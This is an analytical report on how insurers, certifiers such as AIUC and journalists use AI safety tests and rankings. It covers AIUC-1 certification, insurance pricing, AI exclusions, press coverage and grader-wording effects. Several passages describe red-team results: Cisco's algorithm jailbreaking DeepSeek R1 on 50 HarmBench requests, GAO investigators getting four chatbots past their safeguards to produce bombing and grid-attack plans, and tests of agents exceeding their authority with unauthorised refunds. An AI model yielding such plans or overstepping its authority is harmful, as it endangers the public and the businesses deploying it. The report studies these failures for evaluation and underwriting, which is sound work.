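In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues for stress tests. He points out that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that AI is easier to study than most because testers can attack a live system cheaply. Insurers also already know the cost of some consequences, such as intellectual property lawsuits. He adds that early nuclear insurers, with very little data, estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which was the right order of magnitude, unlike a government estimate of one in 20,000. Trout now works for AIUC, although he finished the research before joining.

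The nuclear example shows that insurers can price a risk without much history, but not that AI tests give them the right number. Besides how often attacks succeed, an insurer needs to know how often people will attempt them, how often a failure hurts somebody, and how often the person hurt makes a claim.

### Eligibility, price and contract terms

Insurers can use a test result to decide whether to offer cover, what to charge, or what terms to put in the contract, such as a cap on payouts or a duty to report changes. Each decision needs different evidence. A rough ranking may be enough to decide whether to offer cover, as long as the test identifies the worst systems. Setting a price requires a number that tracks losses. Writing contract terms requires an exact record of what was tested, so that both sides can tell later whether the system has changed.

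AI products change often. In July 2026 AIUC sent a *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response listed changes that should make a financial institution reassess an AI system, including a new model version, a new system prompt, extra tools, and higher transaction limits. An insurer could put the same list into a policy and require the customer to report any of these changes.

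### The AIUC-1 scheme, step by step

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, the standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory and half optional depending on what the agent does. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a limit on which tools the agent can use.

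A vendor goes through six steps:

1. **Scope and gaps.** The vendor picks the agents to certify, usually starting with the riskiest. AIUC's team then helps to find where they fall short of the standard, according to Schellman, an audit firm that AIUC has accredited.
2. **Fixes.** The vendor adds the missing safeguards, policies and documents.
3. **Adversarial testing.** AIUC attacks the live system, looking for leaked data, invented facts, unsafe use of tools, and ways to plant instructions.
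4. **Audit.** An outside firm checks the controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.
5. **Certificate.** AIUC reviews the material and issues a certificate that lasts 12 months. It repeats the technical tests every quarter.
6. **Insurance.** The certificate opens the way to cover for losses that the agent causes.

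The first five steps typically take four to eight weeks.

AIUC illustrates the steps with an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The controls restrict the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and record every tool call. The vendor can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, and the report records the findings, any fixes and the retest. This is much closer to what an insurer needs than a count of harmful answers to a fixed list of questions, because the loss from a wrong refund can be measured in money.

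Limebear, who works for a certified company, writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate. AIUC says it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment. AIUC's own account is the better authority. The difference matters because a customer might assume an outside firm has the final word.

The insurance step uses the test to decide eligibility and, AIUC says, price. According to the company's launch announcement, reprinted in Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025), "the cost and availability of insurance are tied directly to audit results". AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was more cautious about price in an interview for Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025). He compared the audit to airbags and anti-lock brakes, which earn drivers a better rate, and thought that systems that passed could get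 better terms. A discount for passing gives a vendor a reason to meet the standard, but a price based on the detailed results would also give it a reason to exceed it.

### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced that it was the first company with a live policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers voice agents that customers use for support, sales and scheduling. It can pay out, for example, if an agent gives a customer incorrect information.

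ElevenLabs reported that its agents had undergone 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment". The announcement does not give the number of failures, so the test count shows only how extensively AIUC tested the agents. It also omits the premium, the maximum payout and the exclusions.

Even if the agents had passed all 5,835 tests, their true failure rate on similar tests could still be as high as about 0.05% (3/5,835, a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% interval), or about 500 failures per million attempts. Most real calls are not attacks, so the rate for ordinary calls could be much lower, but it could be higher for problems that the tests left out.

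Companies that build agents on the ElevenLabs platform start with up to 75% of the certification requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, certified its voice agent in four weeks, and setting up the testing took less than two hours of engineering time. This makes certification cheaper, but if the platform has a flaw, an insurer that covers many agents built on it could face claims on all of them.

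### One company in four roles

AIUC's structure has drawn more criticism than its tests. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. It also accredits the auditors, whereas separate bodies accredit those who certify companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. He sees the closest precedent in the credit-rating business, where companies pay the agencies that rate them.

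The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. The vendor chooses which agent to certify, so a buyer might see a certificate for a simple booking agent and assume it covers the agent with access to payments. ElevenLabs is also a "technical contributor" that helps shape the standard's requirements for voice agents. Voice specialists probably know most about how voice agents fail, but they gain from requirements that suit their product.

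According to Zeltser, the founders reply that the insurance business corrects these incentives, because AIUC would bear the losses if it certified an unsafe agent.

This is a good argument if AIUC bears a large enough share of the losses. Suppose a certifier earns $40,000 from a certificate, and approving a weak agent adds $100,000 to expected claims. A certifier that paid every claim would lose $60,000 by approving the agent, but one that paid 20% of the claims and passed the rest to other insurers would gain $20,000. In this example, the certifier profits from approving the agent if it pays less than 40% of the claims.

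AIUC's share of the risk is unclear. Kvist said in the ElevenLabs announcement that "leading insurers" were offering cover to companies that earned the certificate, which suggests that those insurers carry at least part of the risk. They therefore have their own reason to check AIUC's work, and they could stop accepting the certificate if claims were high. But the fees come in first, and claims can take years to arrive.

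AIUC, which discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance, told the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". It said that certificates should inform an institution's judgment without replacing it, and that assessing only the underlying model cannot establish whether a deployed agent is properly controlled. If this is right, a model's place in any public ranking is a weak basis for insuring a product built on it.

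### Armilla, Munich Re and others

Armilla, a Toronto company that specialises in AI insurance, developed a policy in 2025 that several insurers at Lloyd's of London underwrite. It can cover damages and legal fees when a chatbot's mistakes harm a customer or someone else, according to March (2025), in *First-of-Its-Kind Insurance Targets Costly AI Hallucinations in Customer Service and Beyond*. GARP, an association of risk managers, describes two Armilla products, liability insurance for companies that deploy AI and a performance guarantee that an AI vendor gives its customers. A group of reinsurers, which are companies that insure insurers, backs the guarantee.

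A performance guarantee makes the test part of the contract. If a vendor promised that its tool would read invoices with 98% accuracy, for example, the contract would have to define an error and specify which invoices count. Before anything went wrong, both sides would also have to agree on how to configure the test.

Armilla evaluates a system technically before it offers cover, and it won't cover medical diagnosis or mental health applications, according to AgentInsured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model*. AgentInsured is an unsigned website, so its claims need to be confirmed with Armilla. If they are accurate, Armilla uses tests to decide which systems are eligible, but excludes some uses whatever the test result. Even then, a better score might not lower the premium.

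Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells AI cover under the name aiSure. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages and evaluated the tool itself. This avoids one of the problems with AIUC, because the company that judges the tool also loses money if its judgment is wrong. A mortgage tool is probably easier to insure than a general chatbot, since it does one job and a lender can identify many of its mistakes from later events.

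Other insurers use questions instead of tests. Beazley's underwriters ask applicants how they govern AI as a condition of cover, and in June 2026 CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. The available cover is small compared with the largest risks. CSIS puts the top limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. A chatbot error at an ordinary company would usually cost much less.

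### Gallagher Re's critique of benchmarks

In June 2026 Gallagher Re published a paper on AI evaluation by Ed Pocock, its global head of cyber security. He argued that existing benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss", as quoted in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). The paper identified five gaps:

- Benchmarks measure performance instead of behaviour, so a high-scoring model can still invent facts or misread instructions.
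- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
- Narrow tests push developers towards similar models.
- Benchmarks do not measure whether many customers' systems would fail at the same time.
- People can give a deployed system an effectively infinite range of inputs, and fixed safeguards cannot cover them all.

Pocock's examples of saturated tests measure ability, not safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. The first gap is therefore less of a problem for safety benchmarks, which measure behaviour, though only under artificial conditions. The last gap applies to every test, but insurers never observe every possible accident either, and a sample of inputs is enough if it resembles the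 inputs the system will receive in use.

Simultaneous failure is the hardest of the five problems to fix with a better benchmark, because a model's safety score would be the same whether failures were independent or simultaneous. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The expected total is $1 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total exceeds $5 million in only about 0.05% of years. If all 100 use one model and fail together, the expected total is the same, but the insurer owes $100 million in 1% of years.

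Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites a real event of this kind, a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider that caused estimated losses of $5 billion to $15 billion.

Many safety tests cover the wrong harms for an insurer. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, says most AI litigation so far has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors. Several public rankings concentrate on weapons and hacking instead, so a model could rank first on one of them and still lead to most of an insurer's claims.

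The paper's other concern is models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to approved partners because it can reportedly find software flaws and build attacks. Pocock said, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced" (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). He warned that insurers could charge extra for uncertainty instead of pricing the actual risk, or treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety.

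The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos on its ability to carry out cyberattacks. An insurer can learn little from those results about whether the model would misquote a refund policy. But access to Mythos is restricted, so few companies need liability cover for it. Insurers may face a larger risk from their cyber policies if attackers get models with similar skills. The institute found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on the same tests.

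Better testing need not be expensive. Risk & Insurance reports that running Claude Opus 4.6 through Artificial Analysis's main capability index cost just under $5,000. That is very little compared with a $25 million policy limit, but it covers only the model, and testing each customer's own system would cost extra.

### Reading a test score as a loss rate

An insurer could go badly wrong by treating a safety score as the loss frequency in the premium formula. In Zhang's study of grader wording, the same DeepSeek V3 answers produced a harmful-response rate of 13.3% under one set of instructions and 37.5% under another. Suppose a hypothetical insurer reads this rate as the yearly chance of a claim, expects a claim to cost $100,000, and adds a 30% loading:

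| | Lenient wording | Strict wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| Supposed expected loss | $13,300 | $37,500 |
| Premium | $17,290 | $48,750 |

The second premium is 2.8 times the first for the same model giving the same answers.

Both premiums are also meaningless, because the rate is a share of harmful test requests and not a number of claims per year. A more sensible insurer would include the missing steps:

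claims per year = harmful requests per year × harmful-response rate × chance that a harmful answer leads to a claim

With 2,000 harmful requests a year and a one in 10,000 chance of a claim, the lenient rate gives 0.0266 claims and an expected loss of $2,660. The strict rate gives 0.075 claims and an expected loss of $7,500. These amounts are more plausible, but they still differ by a factor of 2.8.

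Claims data would remove the discrepancy. If similar customers had made an average of 0.0266 claims a year, the insurer could calculate the last factor from that figure. It would be one in 10,000 for the lenient grader and about one in 28,000 for the strict one, and both would give the same premium. So a score doesn't need to be a true rate of harm to be useful for pricing. But the insurer has to know the configuration and use the same one every time. If a publisher reworded its grader's instructions without saying so, the premium would change even though the risk hadn't.

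### What cyber insurers did with security ratings

Cyber insurers have already made this kind of comparison. Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan companies' systems from the outside and rate their security. In *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's ratings with its own records of insurance claims and notifications from 2018 to 2021. The study covered 12,000 organisations and almost 16,000 company-years, 2.35% of which had an incident. The analysts took each rating at the start of a year and counted the malicious attacks that followed.

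| Bitsight rating at the start of the year | Likelihood of an incident, relative to the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

This is much better evidence for an underwriter than a benchmark score, because the outcome is an event an insurer might have to pay for. Marsh McLennan also did the analysis without giving Bitsight access to its claims records, so Bitsight could not choose a flattering method. Four of the rating's components, led by how quickly a company fixes known software flaws, correlated more strongly with incidents than the overall rating did. Bitsight planned to revise its formula partly in response.

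The study counted incidents but not their cost, so it helps an insurer estimate the frequency of losses but not their size. A company's size may also explain some of the pattern. A second Marsh McLennan study, published in SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, found an incident rate of 1.6% among companies with under $100 million in revenue and 9.9% among those with over $1 billion. This sixfold difference is larger than the gap between Bitsight's best and worst bands. An insurer already learns a company's revenue from the application form, so a rating is worth paying for only if it adds information beyond revenue.

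The second study also covered about 12,000 entities and identified seven factors that predicted incidents. The most predictive was the security of laptops, phones and other devices. For companies with revenue between $500 million and $1 billion, no factor stood out from statistical noise. In a third study, Marsh McLennan matched cyber claims with companies' answers to security questionnaires to find which controls mattered most.

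It is unclear whether anyone has compared an AI safety score with claims in this way. A useful study would need many policies. The Bitsight analysis had roughly 376 incidents (2.35% of 16,000). An insurer with 500 AI policies and the same incident rate would see about 12 a year, too few to divide into five bands. It could pool several years of incidents, as Marsh McLennan did, but by then most of its customers would have changed models.

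Bitsight gives each company its own cyber rating, but a model ranking gives the same score to every company that uses the model. Even a perfectly accurate ranking could not help an insurer choose between two banks with assistants built on the same model, even though only one assistant could access customers' accounts. Tests of the deployed product, such as AIUC's, could reveal that difference, so their results are more worth comparing with claims.

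Insurers can also price without any test. Trout notes that cyber insurance is profitable overall, which he credits partly to crude indicators such as company size, sector and scale of deployment. Premiums set this way still discourage a company from deploying AI recklessly at huge scale, but a company that makes its agent safer pays no less. Trout was responding to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages safety at all.

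### Insurers that exclude AI

An insurer that can't price a risk can refuse it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional forms that exclude generative AI from business liability insurance. Berkley, an insurer, had introduced a broader exclusion in 2025.

| Exclusion | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI, from general liability cover |
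| Verisk CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, from general liability cover |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, from cover for products and completed work |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Use or development of AI, including failure to spot AI content from others, from policies for directors, professional errors and fiduciaries |

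According to Lyons, Verisk's definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning model that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. A company whose model ranked safest on every list would lose the same cover as one whose model ranked last.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites The Information's finding that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it, so these figures don't show how many customers have lost cover. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would hold back to keep their policies attractive, or would charge extra to cover AI instead of excluding it.

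Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that without them an underwriter might refuse a customer altogether. A factory that uses a chatbot for marketing can still insure against fires and falls if the insurer can exclude the chatbot. But AI is hard to separate from the rest of a business. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

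Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports her view that many companies have lost AI cover without ever having bought a policy for it. Some may not have noticed the loss. Her business would benefit if insurers wanted more evidence, but her claim about the market's direction fits the filings.

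Demand for cover seems strong. The Geneva Association, whose members are insurance company chief executives, commissioned a survey of 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*). But respondents were not committing to pay, and an extra 10% might not cover the losses.

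The survey also gives insurers a reason to test applicants. Jia and colleagues found that demand was higher among companies with more exposure to AI risk and more severe past AI failures. This points to adverse selection, in which the customers most eager to buy are also the most likely to claim. An insurer that charged everyone the same would attract too many high-risk companies, and raising the price for everyone would drive the safer ones away first.

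## How do journalists report safety rankings?

Journalists usually get the main number of an AI safety test right but leave out the conditions that produced it. Often the testers had already left some of those conditions out of their announcement. Headlines omit the most, because they have room for a company and a score but not for a configuration. Some reporters include more of the conditions, and a few have reported limits that the testers' announcements left out.

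### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's R1 model became world news in January 2025, largely because it seemed to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. On 31 January Cisco published a security test of R1 that its researchers had carried out with the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench and, for each one, ran an algorithm that looked for a way past the model's safeguards. The algorithm succeeded on all 50, an attack success rate of 100%, compared with 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

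Cisco disclosed a fair amount about the setup. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. They counted a request as a success if the algorithm found a jailbreak for it, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. The whole test cost less than $50. Cisco did not say how many attempts the algorithm made per request, or whether the researchers used DeepSeek's own service or a downloaded copy of the model.

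Cisco also had a commercial interest in the post's conclusion that companies should use third-party guardrails, because it sells them. Cisco noted that its method resembled the one in its AI Defense product.

In the post's summary, Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised" R1's safety mechanisms, but in the results section it dropped the "may" and said that the low budget had reduced safety and security. The researchers had not compared R1 with a version trained at greater expense, so the test could not show what made R1 weak.

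Reporters then changed other details. The test used 50 harmful requests, and Cisco's software got them past the safeguards. In Fortune, *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) called them 50 "common" jailbreak prompts, which suggests tricks that anyone could copy from the internet. The article did not mention HarmBench, the temperature setting or Cisco's product.

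He also compared R1 only with o1-preview, which had the best result of all the models tested. SecurityWeek reported that the others ranged from 36% to 96%, and Gizmodo identified the model at 96% as Meta's Llama 3.1. That popular American model did almost as badly as R1, but a reader who sees only R1 and o1-preview will think R1 was uniquely bad. A commenter on Cisco's post pointed this out.

The headlines went further than the articles. Gizmodo gave DeepSeek an "F", a grade Cisco had not awarded. Futurism titled Tangermann's article *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, although Cisco had run only one kind of test and had not examined, for example, how DeepSeek stores user data.

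Trade publications also introduced errors. Wccftech credited the 50 tests to a different company, Adversa, possibly because Wired had covered both companies' tests in one article. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* changed Cisco's "may have" to "has been", presenting a possibility as fact. It described the temperature setting only in Cisco's words, as the models' "most conservative setting". Temperature controls how random the answers are, but a reader could take that phrase to mean a cautious mode in which the model refuses more. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of about 0.6 for R1.

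Wired's article, *DeepSeek's Safety Guardrails Failed Every Test Researchers Threw at Its AI Chatbot* (2025), was the most informative. It named HarmBench, reported that Llama 3.1 did nearly as badly, and added that the researchers ran R1 on their own machines instead of using DeepSeek's website or app. Cisco's post omitted that last fact, which is probably the one a buyer most needs. The same fact contradicts Wired's headline, because the researchers did not test the chatbot.

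### What 50 out of 50 shows

The 100% figure comes from 50 requests, which is a large enough sample to show that the attack almost always worked. If the attack's true success rate on such requests were p, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be p⁵⁰. At p = 0.929 that chance is 2.5%, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 93% to 100%.

A sample of this size is a bigger problem for comparisons between models. The table converts the reported percentages back into successes out of 50.

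| Model | Successes out of 50 | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 48 | 86% to 99.5% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 15% to 40% |

The test clearly shows that R1 is less secure than o1-preview, but it can't separate R1 from Llama 3.1 because their results differed by only two requests. Gizmodo called R1 the least secure mainstream model to have undergone this type of testing. R1 did have the worst score, but it may not be less secure than Llama 3.1.

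These intervals account only for chance in the selection of requests, not for how much the test setup differed from ordinary use. Most people never run attack software against a chatbot, and people who use DeepSeek's official service also get the risk controls that stopped most of R1's unsafe answers in the company's own tests. Cisco's 100% therefore doesn't apply to the app, and Cisco would have learned no more about the app by running all 400 requests on the downloaded model.

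Cisco's broad conclusion about R1 has held up. That September, NIST reported security shortcomings in R1 and two later DeepSeek models. But Cisco's researchers have since become more careful about relying on single numbers. In 2026, Conley and Chang warned that a success rate measured with single prompts may be an insufficient basis for security decisions.

### Research on press releases

Nobody seems to have systematically measured how AI safety results change on their way into the news, but researchers have done this for health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., BMJ, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed.

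| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers that went beyond the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| An animal result applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists therefore added some exaggeration, but much of it was already in the press release. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories. Some findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so the universities seem to have gained little from them.

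*Claims of causality in health news* (2019), a later trial by Adams and colleagues, tested whether better press releases lead to better news. The researchers randomly assigned 312 releases from nine press offices to different treatments. In some releases they matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, and to others they added a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect.

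Assigning matched releases had a small effect. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had assigned a matched release and 52% when they hadn't. One reason is that press offices did not always use the assigned wording. When the researchers grouped releases by the wording they actually contained, headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time for matched releases and 32% for the others. That comparison is not randomized, so it probably overstates the effect.

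The results for caveats are more relevant to AI testers. When a press release included a caveat about cause, 20% of news stories included one too, but when it didn't, almost none did. The trial found no sign that more cautious releases got less coverage. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019), by Bott and colleagues, suggests that caveats don't put readers off either.

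Dyos and Tangermann both quoted the most striking claim in Cisco's post, that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt". The post had no limitations section for them to quote, and one commenter asked Cisco to include one next time.

Reporters who cover AI may have a harder job than those who cover health. A health reporter who doubts a university's press release can read the journal paper. But a company that tests AI models often publishes its research as a blog post that is also the announcement, so a reporter may not have a more careful document to check.

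### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 grades were easy to turn into a headline because each company received a letter grade. eWeek led with the finding that no major lab had scored above a C+, but said in the second paragraph that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production. It also gave the cut-off date for the evidence, more than two months before the article appeared, so readers could tell that the grades left out later changes.

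Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* told readers more about the graders. It explained that the grades rest largely on public material and company disclosures, and named the four companies that had not answered the survey. It also reported that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A reader who thinks such risks are remote would weigh the grades differently, though none of this makes the grades wrong.

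The Axios article also opened with a finding instead of the ranking. The reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at certain danger thresholds. This was a good choice because readers can check this finding against the companies' old and new policies, but have no way to check a C+ that averages confidential grades.

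Mistral, which received an F, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to grades that depend on a model's built-in safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral also did badly on governance and information sharing. A company can publish a safety policy whether or not it releases its model's weights.

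DeepSeek has received two Fs in the press. The F in Gizmodo was for a model's answers to 50 requests under attack, while the institute's F was for how the company governs itself and what it discloses. A reader who remembers only the grade could easily think the second F confirmed the first.

In December 2026, iAfrica covered Gray Swan's tracker in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026). The full headline added that open models fared worst. The word "independent" needs explanation because Gray Swan sells evaluations to developers that it ranks. The headline is also broader than the summary line beneath it, where Whitehead limited the finding to how models behave as autonomous agents.

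A company thinking of using an open model would also want to know whether the testers ran it with filters. Gray Swan is well placed to get such details into the news because it supplies reporters with press kits. If AI coverage follows the pattern found in the health research, reporters will rarely mention details that Gray Swan leaves out of those kits.

### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

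Reporters can also present a claim more carefully than they received it, as NPR did before the November 2026 US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of how seven AI products answer voters' questions. The testers took the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to reflect what people search for. Gardner (2026), who founded the nonprofit, announced the results on its behalf in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

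In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated a fact that was outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

Gardner did not mention how the testers had accessed each product, but NPR did in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic told NPR that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

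Anthropic's objection matters because voters mostly don't use developer interfaces. Anthropic estimated in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. If the app had extra safeguards that the testers bypassed, Claude's measured rate would be higher than the rate ordinary users encounter, and its place below Copilot might also be wrong.

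The nonprofit's reply is good in principle, because repeating the test on the web interface is the way to settle the question. How strong the reply is depends on how many questions the testers repeated and how close the results were. For example, if they had asked 30 questions on the web and found 10 errors, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. That would support the claim that Claude makes too many mistakes, but not the claim that it makes more than Copilot.

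Companies have raised this objection before. When election officials and researchers tested five models in early 2024, Meta dismissed the findings as "meaningless" because the test did not mirror what users see, PBS reported. Meta had a point about the setup, but a company that objects this way could run the questions through its own app and publish the results.

Other 2026 tests of what sounds like the same thing produced very different headline figures. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation and extremism, published *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). CyberScoop covered a test by States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered one by Forum AI.

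| Tester | Highest figure reported | What it counts | A narrower figure from the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | 90% | Election answers that failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | Nearly 36% had a factual error |
| States United | 88.9% | ChatGPT's lists of primary candidates that were incomplete | No errors in follow-up tests in three states |
| ISD | 29% | Answers that were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 12% could meaningfully mislead a voter |
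| Innovating for the Public Good | 13.9% | Answers about voting that were outdated or inaccurate | 5.9% could mislead a voter |

A reporter could accurately write that chatbots fail 90% of the time on elections or that their error rate has fallen to zero. Some of that difference may be real, because the testers asked different questions of different models, but much of it comes from what each tester counted as a failure. Incomplete answers make up more than half of ISD's 29%, and whether they should count as failures depends on the question. Leaving out a registration deadline could keep someone from voting, while leaving out one of several accepted forms of identification probably wouldn't.

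### The GAO's covert tests

On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced information that could help someone plan an attack, each in under 12 hours. Two produced plans for a bombing and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform's safeguards responded at some point, but investigators got past them.

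The public summary names the four products but labels their results "Platform A" to "Platform D", so a reader can't tell which chatbot produced which plan or which one resisted longest. The investigators also tested each platform in only one scenario, so even the unredacted results would be a poor basis for ranking them.

Nextgov's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) named all four products in its summary line, which was accurate because safeguards on all four had failed. USA Today was less careful in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026). According to the story's summary, investigators got four chatbots to help plan a bombing and an attack on the grid, which most people would take to mean that each chatbot helped with both.

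Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) had a more alarming headline, but it included the companies' complaint that GAO had no control group to show whether someone could have found the same material with a search engine. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid US account, which it said carries a "lower risk profile" and has different moderation rules.

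GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, and argued that the danger lay in assembling it within hours instead of weeks or months. The missing control group weakens that argument, because without people doing the same task with a search engine, GAO could not measure how much time the chatbots saved. It didn't need a control group to show that the safeguards could fail. SpaceXAI's objection about configuration leaves open how Grok would have treated a free account or one from another country.

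One run per platform is enough to prove that something can happen, which was GAO's purpose, but it gives almost no information about how often it happens. The calculation that gives a lower bound of 93% on the true rate for 50 successes out of 50 gives a lower bound of only 2.5% for one success out of one. The companies also told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring, so the headlines in November described older systems.

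ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) took one 21-word sentence to tell readers that investigators had run the experiment once per platform and had not disclosed which platform produced which result.

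## What happens when a decision rests on a ranking that does not hold?

When a ranking depends on the test setup, changing the setup can change which models pass a threshold or which bidder wins a contract, even if the models stay the same. Arithmetic on published results is enough to show this. But no loss appears to have been publicly traced to a fragile AI safety ranking, and the best-documented disputes concern a jailbreak report or a seller's claims about its own product. The clearest precedent for making a rater pay comes from finance.

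### A pass mark

Suppose a buyer will accept only models with a harmful-response rate under 10%. Zhang had one judge grade the same answers from six models under 12 wordings of its instructions. The table shows how many of those wordings would let each model pass, at this limit and at a stricter and a looser one.

| Model | Passes at under 5% | Passes at under 10% | Passes at under 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
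| MiniMax M2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With a 10% cutoff, whether three of the six models pass depends on the wording, so the buyer could end up with five acceptable models or only two. Sonnet scored 10.1% under one wording and would have passed if a single answer had been graded differently.

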